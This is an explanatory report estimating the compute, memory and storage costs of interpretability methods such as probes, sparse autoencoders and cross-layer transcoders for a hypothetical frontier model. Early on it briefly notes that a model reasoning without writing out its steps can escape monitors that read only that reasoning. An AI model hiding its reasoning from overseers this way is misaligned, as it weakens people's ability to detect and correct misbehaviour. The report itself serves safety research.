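# What interpretability costs at frontier scale and who will pay for it

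## Interpretability methods and the three kinds of cost

Interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on a very large body of text, and training adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters) until the model predicts text well. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, developers have no account of what any particular parameter is for.

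Companies and governments have a practical interest in such an account because a model's outputs alone may not reveal that it is misbehaving. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A safety team that reads only the written reasoning of such a model will miss more of what goes on inside it. The financial cost of examining a model's internals depends on its size and how much of it one wants to understand.

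### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

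Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each token has a separate vector at every layer, so a 1,000-token passage going through 100 layers produces 100,000 vectors in the residual stream alone. A good part of the expense of interpretability comes from the number of these vectors.

The MLP expands the vector into a wider middle layer and then narrows it again. A neuron is one unit of this middle layer and outputs a single number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Each neuron has its own fixed vector. When the neuron is active, the MLP multiplies that vector by the neuron's output and adds the product to the residual stream.

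### Why researchers thought neurons mix concepts

Early researchers studied neurons, which look like the obvious parts to study, but many neurons responded to several things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

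The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Concepts can then share neurons, so an observer can no longer match each neuron to one meaning. Sharing does little harm to the network as long as the concepts rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most text. A passage of Korean, for example, seldom contains an English academic citation.

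*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other reasons for giving up on neurons: representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons at once. Much of the field therefore moved to features, which are directions in a model's activations that researchers learn from data and hope will each stand for one concept. Features are expensive because finding them requires training a second network. Tigges and colleagues now argue that neurons are more readable than researchers assumed, and if so, this expense may be partly avoidable.

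### Four levels of ambition

An interpretability budget can pay for four things, from least to most ambitious: a probe for one behaviour, a dictionary at one layer, dictionaries on every layer with circuit tracing, and an interpretable architecture.

**A probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a request concerns building a weapon. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. For a model of width 16,000, this takes about 16,000 weights. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, which seem to improve detection. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons selected by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search detected harmful text without any labels,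 though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe gives no information about properties that nobody thought to label.

**A dictionary at one layer** covers properties that nobody chose in advance. Dictionary learning means training a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock. Bricken and colleagues write the idea as

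x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the token in question. Nearly all the f's should be zero for any given token.

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder computes the strengths from x, setting any negative value to zero, and its decoder adds up the directions to reconstruct x. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction together with a penalty on the total strength of the active features (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

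Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and found that more training data made the features sharper. Even a toy model therefore needed a lot of data and a dictionary many times larger than the layer it described. A single dictionary also shows only what the model represents at one point in its computation, not how the model computed it.

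**Dictionaries on every layer, with circuit tracing**, address that gap. Researchers use them to try to follow a computation from the input through successive features to the output. The usual tool is the transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its own input. Because a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, researchers can ask which earlier features activated a later one. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features can write to every later layer, which shortens the chains of features researchers have to follow.

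In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nuppal traces behaviours in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by replacing parts of every layer with three kinds of transcoder. One kind handles which positions attention reads from, one handles the information attention moves, and one handles the MLP. A buyer at this level pays for a set of transcoders on each layer and for the work of connecting them.

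Researchers who trace circuits hope to read a network as one reads a computer program, with a description that holds for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why even a good dictionary of features may not make this possible. Features have to communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some of the connections that researchers compute between them may be by-products of crowding that do nothing useful. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens. Lindsey writes that full decomposition was historically the main agenda of Anthropic's team, but that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help safety within 18 months, such as monitoring activations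 for misbehaviour.

**An interpretable architecture** is a model that its developers design or train from the start so that its parts are easier to understand. This is the most ambitious option because a company cannot add it to an existing model and has to train its product differently.

Bricken and colleagues tried this approach before they turned to dictionaries. They expected it to work but to greatly reduce performance. The result was worse than that, because the neurons still mixed concepts even when a model was forced to use one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition. They explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations each require a different next token.

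- If the neuron responds to one situation only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its average error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8.
- If the neuron responds to two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its average error is ln 2, or about 0.7.

The neuron with mixed meanings predicts better, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce language models whose neurons each have one meaning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a toy case and some failed attempts, and other researchers have continued with less absolute goals. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), for example, divides the MLP into small groups of neurons and allows each group to write to only one coordinate of the residual stream. One of its models has 10 layers and a width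 of 512, which is far below frontier scale.

### Compute, memory and performance loss

Compute is the number of arithmetic steps, or operations (FLOPs), that a job takes. Two rules of thumb cover most of the estimates:

- Running a model forward over text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.
- Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token.

The 2 counts two operations, because a network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and then adds the product to a total. Training includes that forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because it has to compute the effects of changes in both the activations and the parameters. That adds 4 operations, for a total of 6. The rules leave out some of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text, but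 they are accurate enough for budgeting. They apply to sparse autoencoders as well as language models, although designs that skip inactive features can use less computation than the rules predict.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many alternative MLPs (the experts) and uses only a few of them for any one token. For these models, the parameter count in the compute rules is the number of active parameters, but memory depends on the total because all the experts have to be available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which needs memory for all 47 billion of its parameters but uses only 13 billion per token.

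The memory cost of a job is the space it takes up on the processors and in storage. A team training a dictionary has to hold the dictionary, store or regenerate the activations it learns from, and possibly keep the original model loaded at the same time. A job can require a manageable number of operations and still not fit on the available machines.

Performance loss is the drop in a model's ability that an interpretability method causes, or the extra compute needed to avoid the drop. A probe that only observes activations or a dictionary that runs alongside the model causes none, since the model's answers stay the same. Replacing the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions does cause a loss, because no reconstruction is perfect. Shu and colleagues describe the usual test, which is to make this replacement and measure how much worse the model predicts text. With an interpretable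 architecture, every customer gets a weaker model unless the company spends more on training to make up the difference.

Labelling features also takes effort. When language models write the labels, as in the work of Tigges and colleagues, most of that effort is compute.

### The reference case

Laboratories do not publish the designs of their best models, so the reference case for these estimates is a hypothetical frontier model. We assume that it has 100 layers and a width of 16,000, and that its training took 10^26 operations.

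The training figure has the best support. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such disclosures are rare. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing the data has a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

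The pseudonymous backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. So 10^26 is on the high side for a typical Claude model of 2026 and may be too low for the largest.

If the model has a conventional design without experts, its number of layers and width determine its number of parameters. Attention uses about 4 × width² parameters per layer, and an MLP whose middle layer is four times as wide as the residual stream uses about 8 × width². With a width of 16,000, the total of 12 × width² is about 3 billion parameters per layer, or roughly 300 billion across 100 layers. At 6 operations per parameter per token, 10^26 operations are enough to train the model on about 54 trillion tokens. The model has 64,000 neurons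 per layer, or 6.4 million in all.

Outsiders' guesses at the active parameter counts of real models fall in the same range, though they change a lot. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered a guess for the Claude Opus 4 series from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a firmer comparison. One of the largest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a 3-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot made by further training the earlier Kimi K3. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so the 3 trillion figure is probably rounded.

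| | Reference case | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 100 | 93 |
| Width | 16,000 | 7,168 |
| Total parameters | about 300 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | about 300 billion | 104 billion |
| Operations per token, forward pass | about 6 × 10^11 | about 2 × 10^11 |
| Training tokens | about 54 trillion | undisclosed |
| Training operations | 10^26 | undisclosed |

NVIDIA, which also hosts Kimi K3, lists the size of its training data as undisclosed, so nobody outside Moonshot can work out the training compute exactly. The 6-operations rule still allows a rough check. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for an earlier model, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Kimi K2, to reach 10^26 operations, so it very likely used less compute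 than the reference case.

The reference case is thus wider than Kimi K3 and uses more compute per token, but it has far fewer parameters to store and far fewer neurons. Estimates based on it will tend to overstate the compute needed for a model like Kimi K3 and understate the memory. Kimi K3 has about 250 million neurons, with 896 experts of 3,072 neurons each in nearly every layer, although only a small fraction of them are used for any one token.

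Training a probe is the cheapest item on the list, and its cost can already be estimated. Suppose a team trains one on 10,000 labelled passages of 1,000 tokens each. Running the reference model over those 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model. Fitting the probe itself adds a negligible amount, so the labelled passages will probably cost more than the compute.

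## Compute needed to train a dictionary

Training a dictionary takes far more compute than training a probe, and the dictionary sometimes has more parameters than the model it describes. The two rules of thumb for compute are still enough to estimate the amount needed.

### A dictionary for one layer

A sparse autoencoder consists mainly of two tables of weights, the encoder and the decoder. If the activations have width d and the dictionary has M features, each table has one weight for every combination of activation dimension and feature, or dM weights. The autoencoder therefore has about 2dM parameters. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training takes about 12dM operations per token.

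The team also has to run the studied model over the text to produce the activations. This takes 2N operations per token, where N is the model's number of active parameters. Training on T tokens therefore takes about

T × (12dM + 2N) operations.

To apply this to the reference case, we need a dictionary size and a token count. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of activations from one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so outsiders cannot work out what that run cost. A dictionary of the same size on one layer of the reference model would cost the following:

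- The dictionary takes 12 × 16,000 × 16 million, or about 3.1 × 10^12 operations per token.
- The forward pass of the model takes 2 × 300 billion, or 6 × 10^11 operations per token.
- The total is about 3.7 × 10^12 operations per token, or 1.5 × 10^23 for 40 billion tokens.

This is about 0.15% of the compute used to train the reference model. This estimate is probably a little low for a dictionary of this size, because Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train theirs until it stopped improving.

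The size of the dictionary determines which of the two terms is larger. In a conventional model with L layers, N is about 12d²L, so training the dictionary takes more compute than the forward pass once M exceeds 2dL. In the reference case, that threshold is 3.2 million features. Small experiments fall well below it. Training 16,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with 200 million tokens takes about 9 × 10^17 operations, and running Gemma accounts for nine tenths of them.

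The forward pass can also take more compute than the formula implies. Neighbouring tokens in a passage tend to have related activations, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper, reports that dictionaries come out significantly worse if the team does not shuffle the tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, mixes its data by keeping 512 random tokens from each passage and discarding the rest. If the passages were 4,096 tokens long, the model would process eight tokens for every one that the dictionary learned from. In the reference case, the forward pass would then take more compute than training the dictionary. A team can avoid this waste by storing all the activations and shuffling them later, if it has the disk space.

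### A cross-layer transcoder for the whole model

For a cross-layer transcoder, let M be the total number of features on all L layers. The encoder still has dM weights, because each feature reads from only one layer. The decoder is larger because a feature needs a separate set of d weights for every layer it writes to. A feature on the first layer writes to all L layers and a feature on the last layer writes to one, so the average is about L/2. The decoder therefore has about L/2 times as many weights as before, and the formula becomes

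T × (6dM × (1 + L/2) + 2N) operations.

Ameisen and colleagues published cost estimates for two Gemma 2 models, along with the number of features and tokens, which makes a check possible. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) lists the widths of the two models, and Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), confirms that the 2B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion.

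| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Transcoder features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Transcoder training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Operations according to the formula | 3.9 × 10^20 | 7.2 × 10^21 |
| Operations according to Ameisen and colleagues | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^21 |
| Operations to pretrain the model | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
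| Transcoder as a share of pretraining | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The formula comes within about 4% of both estimates. The shares are small only because the transcoders train on so little text. The transcoder for the 2B model has about 65 billion parameters, over thirty times as many as Gemma, but trains on 1/2,000 as many tokens.

The percentages depend on what counts as pretraining. The 2B model's share falls to 1.2% if its parameter count includes the table that turns tokens into vectors, which brings the total to 2.6 billion. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline*, Google also trained both models to imitate a larger one with 27 billion parameters. Counting a forward pass of that larger model over the same text would reduce the shares to roughly 0.3% and 0.8%. "About 1 to 2 percent" is a fair summary for a model that learned directly from text, as in the reference case.

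The reference case uses the settings of Anthropic's largest published cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training a transcoder with those settings on the reference model would take about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 2.4% of the model's training compute. The transcoder would have about 24 trillion parameters but only 300,000 features per layer, about a fiftieth of the number Gao and colleagues used on a single layer of GPT-4.

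Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, would need only about 10^23 operations for the same number of features and tokens, or 0.1% of the model's training compute. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the cross-layer design is still worth the extra compute. They found that it matched or beat per-layer transcoders trained with the same compute, because it needs fewer features to reach a given quality. But the extra compute per feature rises with depth. A cross-layer feature takes about five times as much compute as an ordinary one in an 18-layer model, like one of the two they studied, and about 25 times as much in the reference case. Their result may not hold for a model that deep.

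### H100 hours and dollars

The H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, is a convenient unit of compute because AI companies still rent it in large numbers. Its peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second. Ameisen and colleagues assume that training runs at half that speed, or about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per hour, and estimate on that basis that training the two Gemma transcoders takes 210 and 3,844 H100 hours.

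According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), renting an H100 cost $2.95 per hour on November 28, 2026. At that price:

| Job | Operations | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder for Gemma 2 2B | 3.8 × 10^20 | 210 | $620 |
| Transcoder for Gemma 2 9B | 6.9 × 10^21 | 3,844 | $11,300 |
| Reference case, one layer, 16 million features | 1.5 × 10^23 | 82,000 | $240,000 |
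| Reference case, cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 million | $3.9 million |
| Training the reference model itself | 10^26 | 56 million | $164 million |

The student's experiment on Gemma would cost about $1.50, so researchers can test new dictionary designs on small models very cheaply.

Rental prices vary by source and from month to month. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 for completed rentals. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, cites data from the trading platform Ornn showing a rise from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, which could push prices down again. Because prices change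 so often, a budget in GPU-hours will stay valid longer than one in dollars.

The assumption of 50% efficiency matters more than the price. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports a complete run on Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model. The transcoder had 65,536 features on each of 16 layers and trained on 300 million tokens. The formula gives about 3.5 × 10^19 operations, which would take 19 H100 hours at half of peak speed. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours, so the GPUs achieved about 7% of their peak by this count. Their true efficiency was probably even lower, because the library skips some operations that the formula includes.

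At 7% efficiency, the cross-layer transcoder for the reference case would cost about $27 million instead of $3.9 million. A frontier laboratory with specialist engineers should do better than an academic group using one machine, but a budget that assumes 50% efficiency needs a measured test run to support it.

### Sparse kernels

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists the six calculations, of 2dM operations each, that make up the 12dM operations in the single-layer formula. One is the encoder's forward pass. The other five are the decoder's forward pass and the steps that calculate how to adjust the weights. Almost all the work in these five is multiplication by zero, because only a few dozen or a few hundred features are active on any token.

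Sparse kernels skip multiplications by zero, but they cannot shorten the encoder's forward pass, because the program has to compute every feature's response to find out which features are active. Gao and colleagues therefore put the theoretical compute saving at up to six times. They also report that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than their optimised code at the largest sizes.

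A cross-layer transcoder should benefit more from sparse kernels because most of its weights are in the decoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate a saving of up to a factor of L/2 for a model with L layers, but they had not implemented sparse kernels, and their Gemma estimates do not include this saving. Zhuo and colleagues have since measured the gain on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 36 layers and therefore a theoretical limit of 18 times. On 128 GPUs, the time for one training step fell from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a speedup of 2.9 times. Much of this came from dividing the work differently between the GPUs, which alone reduced the time to 0.552 seconds. Skipping zeros then made training about 1.6 times faster.

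The main drawback of sparse kernels is the engineering time they require, and they also somewhat limit how features can become active. Many teams use JumpReLU, in which a feature is active if its response exceeds a learned threshold. The number of active features varies from token to token and is high early in training, which makes sparse kernels slower than ordinary ones at that stage. For the widest dictionaries that Draye and colleagues tested, sparse kernels were faster only below about 100 active features per token. JumpReLU training also uses some information from inactive features, which a sparse kernel would discard.

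The alternative is TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. It suits sparse kernels well, and it was also more accurate in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments at ByteDance. A version that shares a total of 360 active features among all the layers left 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, while JumpReLU left 32% unexplained with 452 active features. Large projects therefore seem to have little reason not to use sparse kernels.

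### Switch autoencoders

Switch autoencoders reduce the compute needed for the encoder's forward pass, which sparse kernels do not, by using the idea behind mixture-of-experts models. Mudide and colleagues split the dictionary into several smaller autoencoders, called experts, and train a small router to send each activation vector to one of them. With 64 experts of equal size, the encoder computes responses for only one sixty-fourth of the features on each token.

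On GPT-2, Switch autoencoders often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK autoencoders with about a tenth of the compute. But they needed more features, because the router sends some activations that share a concept to different experts, and each expert has to learn its own copy. Mudide and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of the Switch features had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in an ordinary TopK autoencoder. A buyer who wants the list of features therefore has more entries to store and label, including more duplicates.

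The savings are also less certain for circuit tracing. Transcoders have to predict MLP outputs, and switch autoencoders did worse on MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, which has a width of 768, and some used one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Mudide and colleagues expect the savings to grow on larger models, but this is unconfirmed.

For a single layer of a frontier model, the forward pass limits what either technique can save. These are the figures for the reference case, again with 16 million features and 40 billion tokens:

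| | Dictionary operations per token | Forward-pass operations per token | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No savings | 3.1 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^11 | 82,000 | $240,000 |
| Sparse kernels at their theoretical limit | 5.1 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^11 | 25,000 | $73,000 |
| Switch autoencoder with a tenfold saving | 3.1 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^11 | 20,000 | $59,000 |

Cutting the compute used to train the dictionary sixfold reduces total compute by a factor of only 3.3, and cutting it tenfold reduces the total by a factor of 4. After that, the best way to save compute is to train several dictionaries on the same activations, so that the team runs the forward pass only once.

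### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

A team can initialize a cross-layer transcoder from ordinary transcoders instead of random weights. The team trains one ordinary transcoder on each layer, copies the weights across, and sets the new decoder weights for later layers to zero. The cross-layer transcoder then starts training with a working description of every layer and mainly has to learn the connections between layers.

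With equal numbers of features and tokens, training the single-layer transcoders for the reference case takes about 4% as much compute as training the cross-layer one. The method therefore saves compute overall if it shortens the cross-layer run by more than 4%, and a team that already has single-layer transcoders needs an even smaller reduction. That seems easy to achieve, though how much time the method saves on a large model is uncertain.

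It may also make the result worse. Training that starts with similar features on successive layers may never merge them into one, and the team would then pay for a cross-layer transcoder that behaves much like the single-layer ones.

### Common budgeting errors

Training a dictionary of 16 million features on one layer takes 0.15% of the reference model's training compute. Training a dictionary of that size for each of the model's 100 layers takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 12% of the model's training compute, and costs about $20 million at 50% efficiency. Nearly all of the increase comes from the dictionaries, because collecting activations from every layer takes no more operations than collecting them from one. The most serious error is therefore to quote the figure for one layer as if it covered the whole model.

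Many budgets also cover only the final run. Before that run, a team has to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the strength of the penalty on active features. Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five penalty strengths for one type of autoencoder they used as a comparison. Testing every combination takes 20 runs, and each of theirs used about 51 billion tokens, more than the main run on GPT-4. This was feasible because the model was GPT-2. For their large autoencoders, they extrapolated the learning rates from small ones. Running 20 trials at full size would multiply the compute needed for a dictionary by 20, while 20 trials with a tenth of the features and a tenth of the tokens would add about 20%.

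Some full-size runs will still fail. With JumpReLU, a team cannot predict from the penalty how many features will be active at the end of training, so it may have to train several times to reach its target. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token and ended with 452. In the same run, 41% of the features were dead, meaning they had stopped responding to any input, compared with about 3% for TopK. Dead features take as much compute to train as live ones, unless sparse kernels skip them. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive, so the compute per live feature was almost three times the compute per feature overall. Their own methods reduced the share of dead features to 7% in the 16-million-feature autoencoder.

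A successful run may also need repeating, because two autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features if they start from different random weights (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond SAEs*). Someone using a dictionary as evidence about a model, for instance in a safety case, would want to know which features appear in both. *Beyond SAEs* proposes a more consistent method, but it solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector, which takes more compute than a single pass through an encoder.

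Beyond the main run, a reasonable budget might allow 20% of that run's cost for small trials, plus one failed run at full size and one repeat with different starting weights. The total is then about 3.2 times the cost of a single run, or about $12 million for the cross-layer transcoder in the reference case at 50% efficiency.

### New models and chat versions

A dictionary is specific to one set of weights. When a company trains a new model from scratch, the same direction in the new model's activations will usually stand for something else. The old dictionary is therefore of no direct use, and the company has to pay to train a new one for each generation.

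It is less clear whether a company can reuse a dictionary when it trains a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model. The chat model has the same width and layers, so the base model's dictionary will still run on it, though probably with larger errors. Anthropic's practice suggests that the dictionary's training data should at least match the finished model's. Ameisen and colleagues trained their dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mixture of pretraining text and data from later training, but used only pretraining text for a research model that had no later training.

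Other teams have trained new dictionaries on chat models. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes training a new transcoder for each MLP studied in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a 10-billion-token set of web text. The transcoders had mostly stopped improving after about 4,000 steps. None of these teams tested whether a dictionary trained on the base model would have done nearly as well.

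To test whether a dictionary trained on the base model still works on the chat model, a company can measure its reconstruction error on conversations. Running the reference model and a 16-million-feature dictionary over 10 million tokens takes about 9 H100 hours, or $27. If the error is much higher than on the base model, the company can continue training the dictionary on activations from the chat model. If a tenth of the original tokens is enough, this would cost about $24,000 per layer, compared with $240,000 for training a new dictionary.

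## Memory, storage and network traffic

Storing the activations for dictionaries that cover a whole model can cost more than the compute. GPU memory and network speed can also limit what a team can train.

The most detailed public figures come from Google DeepMind, which has released dictionaries for every layer of several Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first release, which contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), the work used about 15% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the larger model that Gemma learned to imitate. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk.

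That much compute would take about 36,000 H100 hours at half of peak speed and cost $106,000 at November 2026 prices. At $20 per terabyte per month, a rough but typical price for cloud storage, the disks would cost $450,000 a month, so the storage bill would exceed the compute bill in about a week. Google owns its disks and chips, so its costs were probably lower.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the second release, covers Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. That is about five times as much data as in the first release, though even the largest Gemma 3 model has less than a tenth of the reference model's parameters.

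### Holding the dictionary in GPU memory

During training, the GPUs have to hold both the dictionary's weights and the optimizer state, which for Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights, consists of two running averages per weight. One is of the weight's recent gradients (how much a small change in the weight would change the error), and the other is of their squares. At full precision, the weight and its two averages take 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter. Storing the weight in 2 bytes and each average in 1 reduces the total to 4 bytes per parameter.

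Suppose a company wants 100 million features on one layer of the reference model. The dictionary would have 2dM, or 3.2 trillion, parameters, more than ten times as many as the model itself. Its weights and optimizer state would take about 13 terabytes at 4 bytes per parameter, or 38 terabytes at 12 bytes for full precision. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the company would need at least 160 GPUs for the 4-byte recipe and 480 for full precision. In practice it would need considerably more, because gradients and temporary results also take up memory.

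The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers in the model if the number of features per layer stays the same. Doubling the layers doubles the number of features, and each feature writes to about twice as many layers, so the decoder has about four times as many weights. In the reference case, the transcoder's 24 trillion parameters take about 98 terabytes at 4 bytes each, enough to fill the memory of over 1,200 H100s. With that many GPUs, the 1.3 million H100 hours of training would take about six weeks. The transcoder would not fit in the memory of 300 GPUs, so a team with that many could not train it over six months instead.

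*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse kernels made the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The kernels do not solve the memory problem, because the number of parameters still grows with the square. Any feature may become active, so all the weights have to be available. The team spread the decoder over many chips, but released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, the team's multi-layer dictionaries cover only four selected layers.

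### Training at lower precision

The 4-byte recipe saves two thirds of the memory for weights and optimizer state. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 study by chanind-goodfire, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, tests how this affects quality. It compares eleven precision recipes on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model. The autoencoders in the main comparison had 32,768 features and trained on 500 million tokens, usually with three runs per recipe.

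The standard benchmark measures how well a few features can solve each of 113 classification tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 4-byte recipe lowered the score by 0.003 on Gemma and 0.002 on Qwen. Scores varied more than that between full-precision runs that differed only in random seed, so by this measure the saving caused almost no loss in quality.

The results were very different in a second test, which used rare tokens with unusually large activations, such as the first token in each sequence. The study had left these tokens out of training. On Gemma, the first token's activations are about 14 times as large as normal ones. When the optimizer state used 8 bits or fewer per number, reconstruction errors on these tokens were 23 to 66 times as large as with full precision. With 16 bits, they were only about 1.2 times as large. The increase also varied by model. With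 the 4-byte recipe, errors were 23 times as large on Gemma but less than 6 times as large on Qwen.

Most of the added error comes from how the optimizer rounds. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding to the nearest one can erase a small change to a running average every time. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A change of a tenth of the gap between two values then moves the stored number by the full gap one time in ten, which is correct on average. This reduced the error on Gemma from 23 times to about twice that of full precision, used no extra memory and made each training step 1.6% slower.

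Low precision also disturbs the learned thresholds of JumpReLU autoencoders. With otherwise the same settings, 17 features were active per token at full precision, 70 with an 8-bit optimizer state, and 86 when stochastic rounding was added. Keeping only the thresholds' optimizer state at full precision largely restored the original behaviour, but this fix was tested in only one short run.

In the study, an autoencoder with 1,048,576 features trained on a single H100 that also held Gemma 2 2B, using 56.5 gibibytes of memory at its peak. Lower precision allowed one doubling of the dictionary's size, and recomputing temporary results instead of keeping them in memory allowed another. Recomputing made each step 39% slower at 524,288 features. But chanind-goodfire ran the million-feature autoencoder for only 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens, and tested quality only up to 524,288 features. At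 the speed of those 200 steps, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours.

In the reference case, a dictionary of a million features would not fit on one H100, because the width of 16,000 makes it seven times as large. It is also unclear whether the recipe is safe at 100 million features. Errors on rare tokens generally grew with dictionary size and the amount of training, even at full precision, so a team should test for them at the size it plans to use.

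### Storing activations on disk

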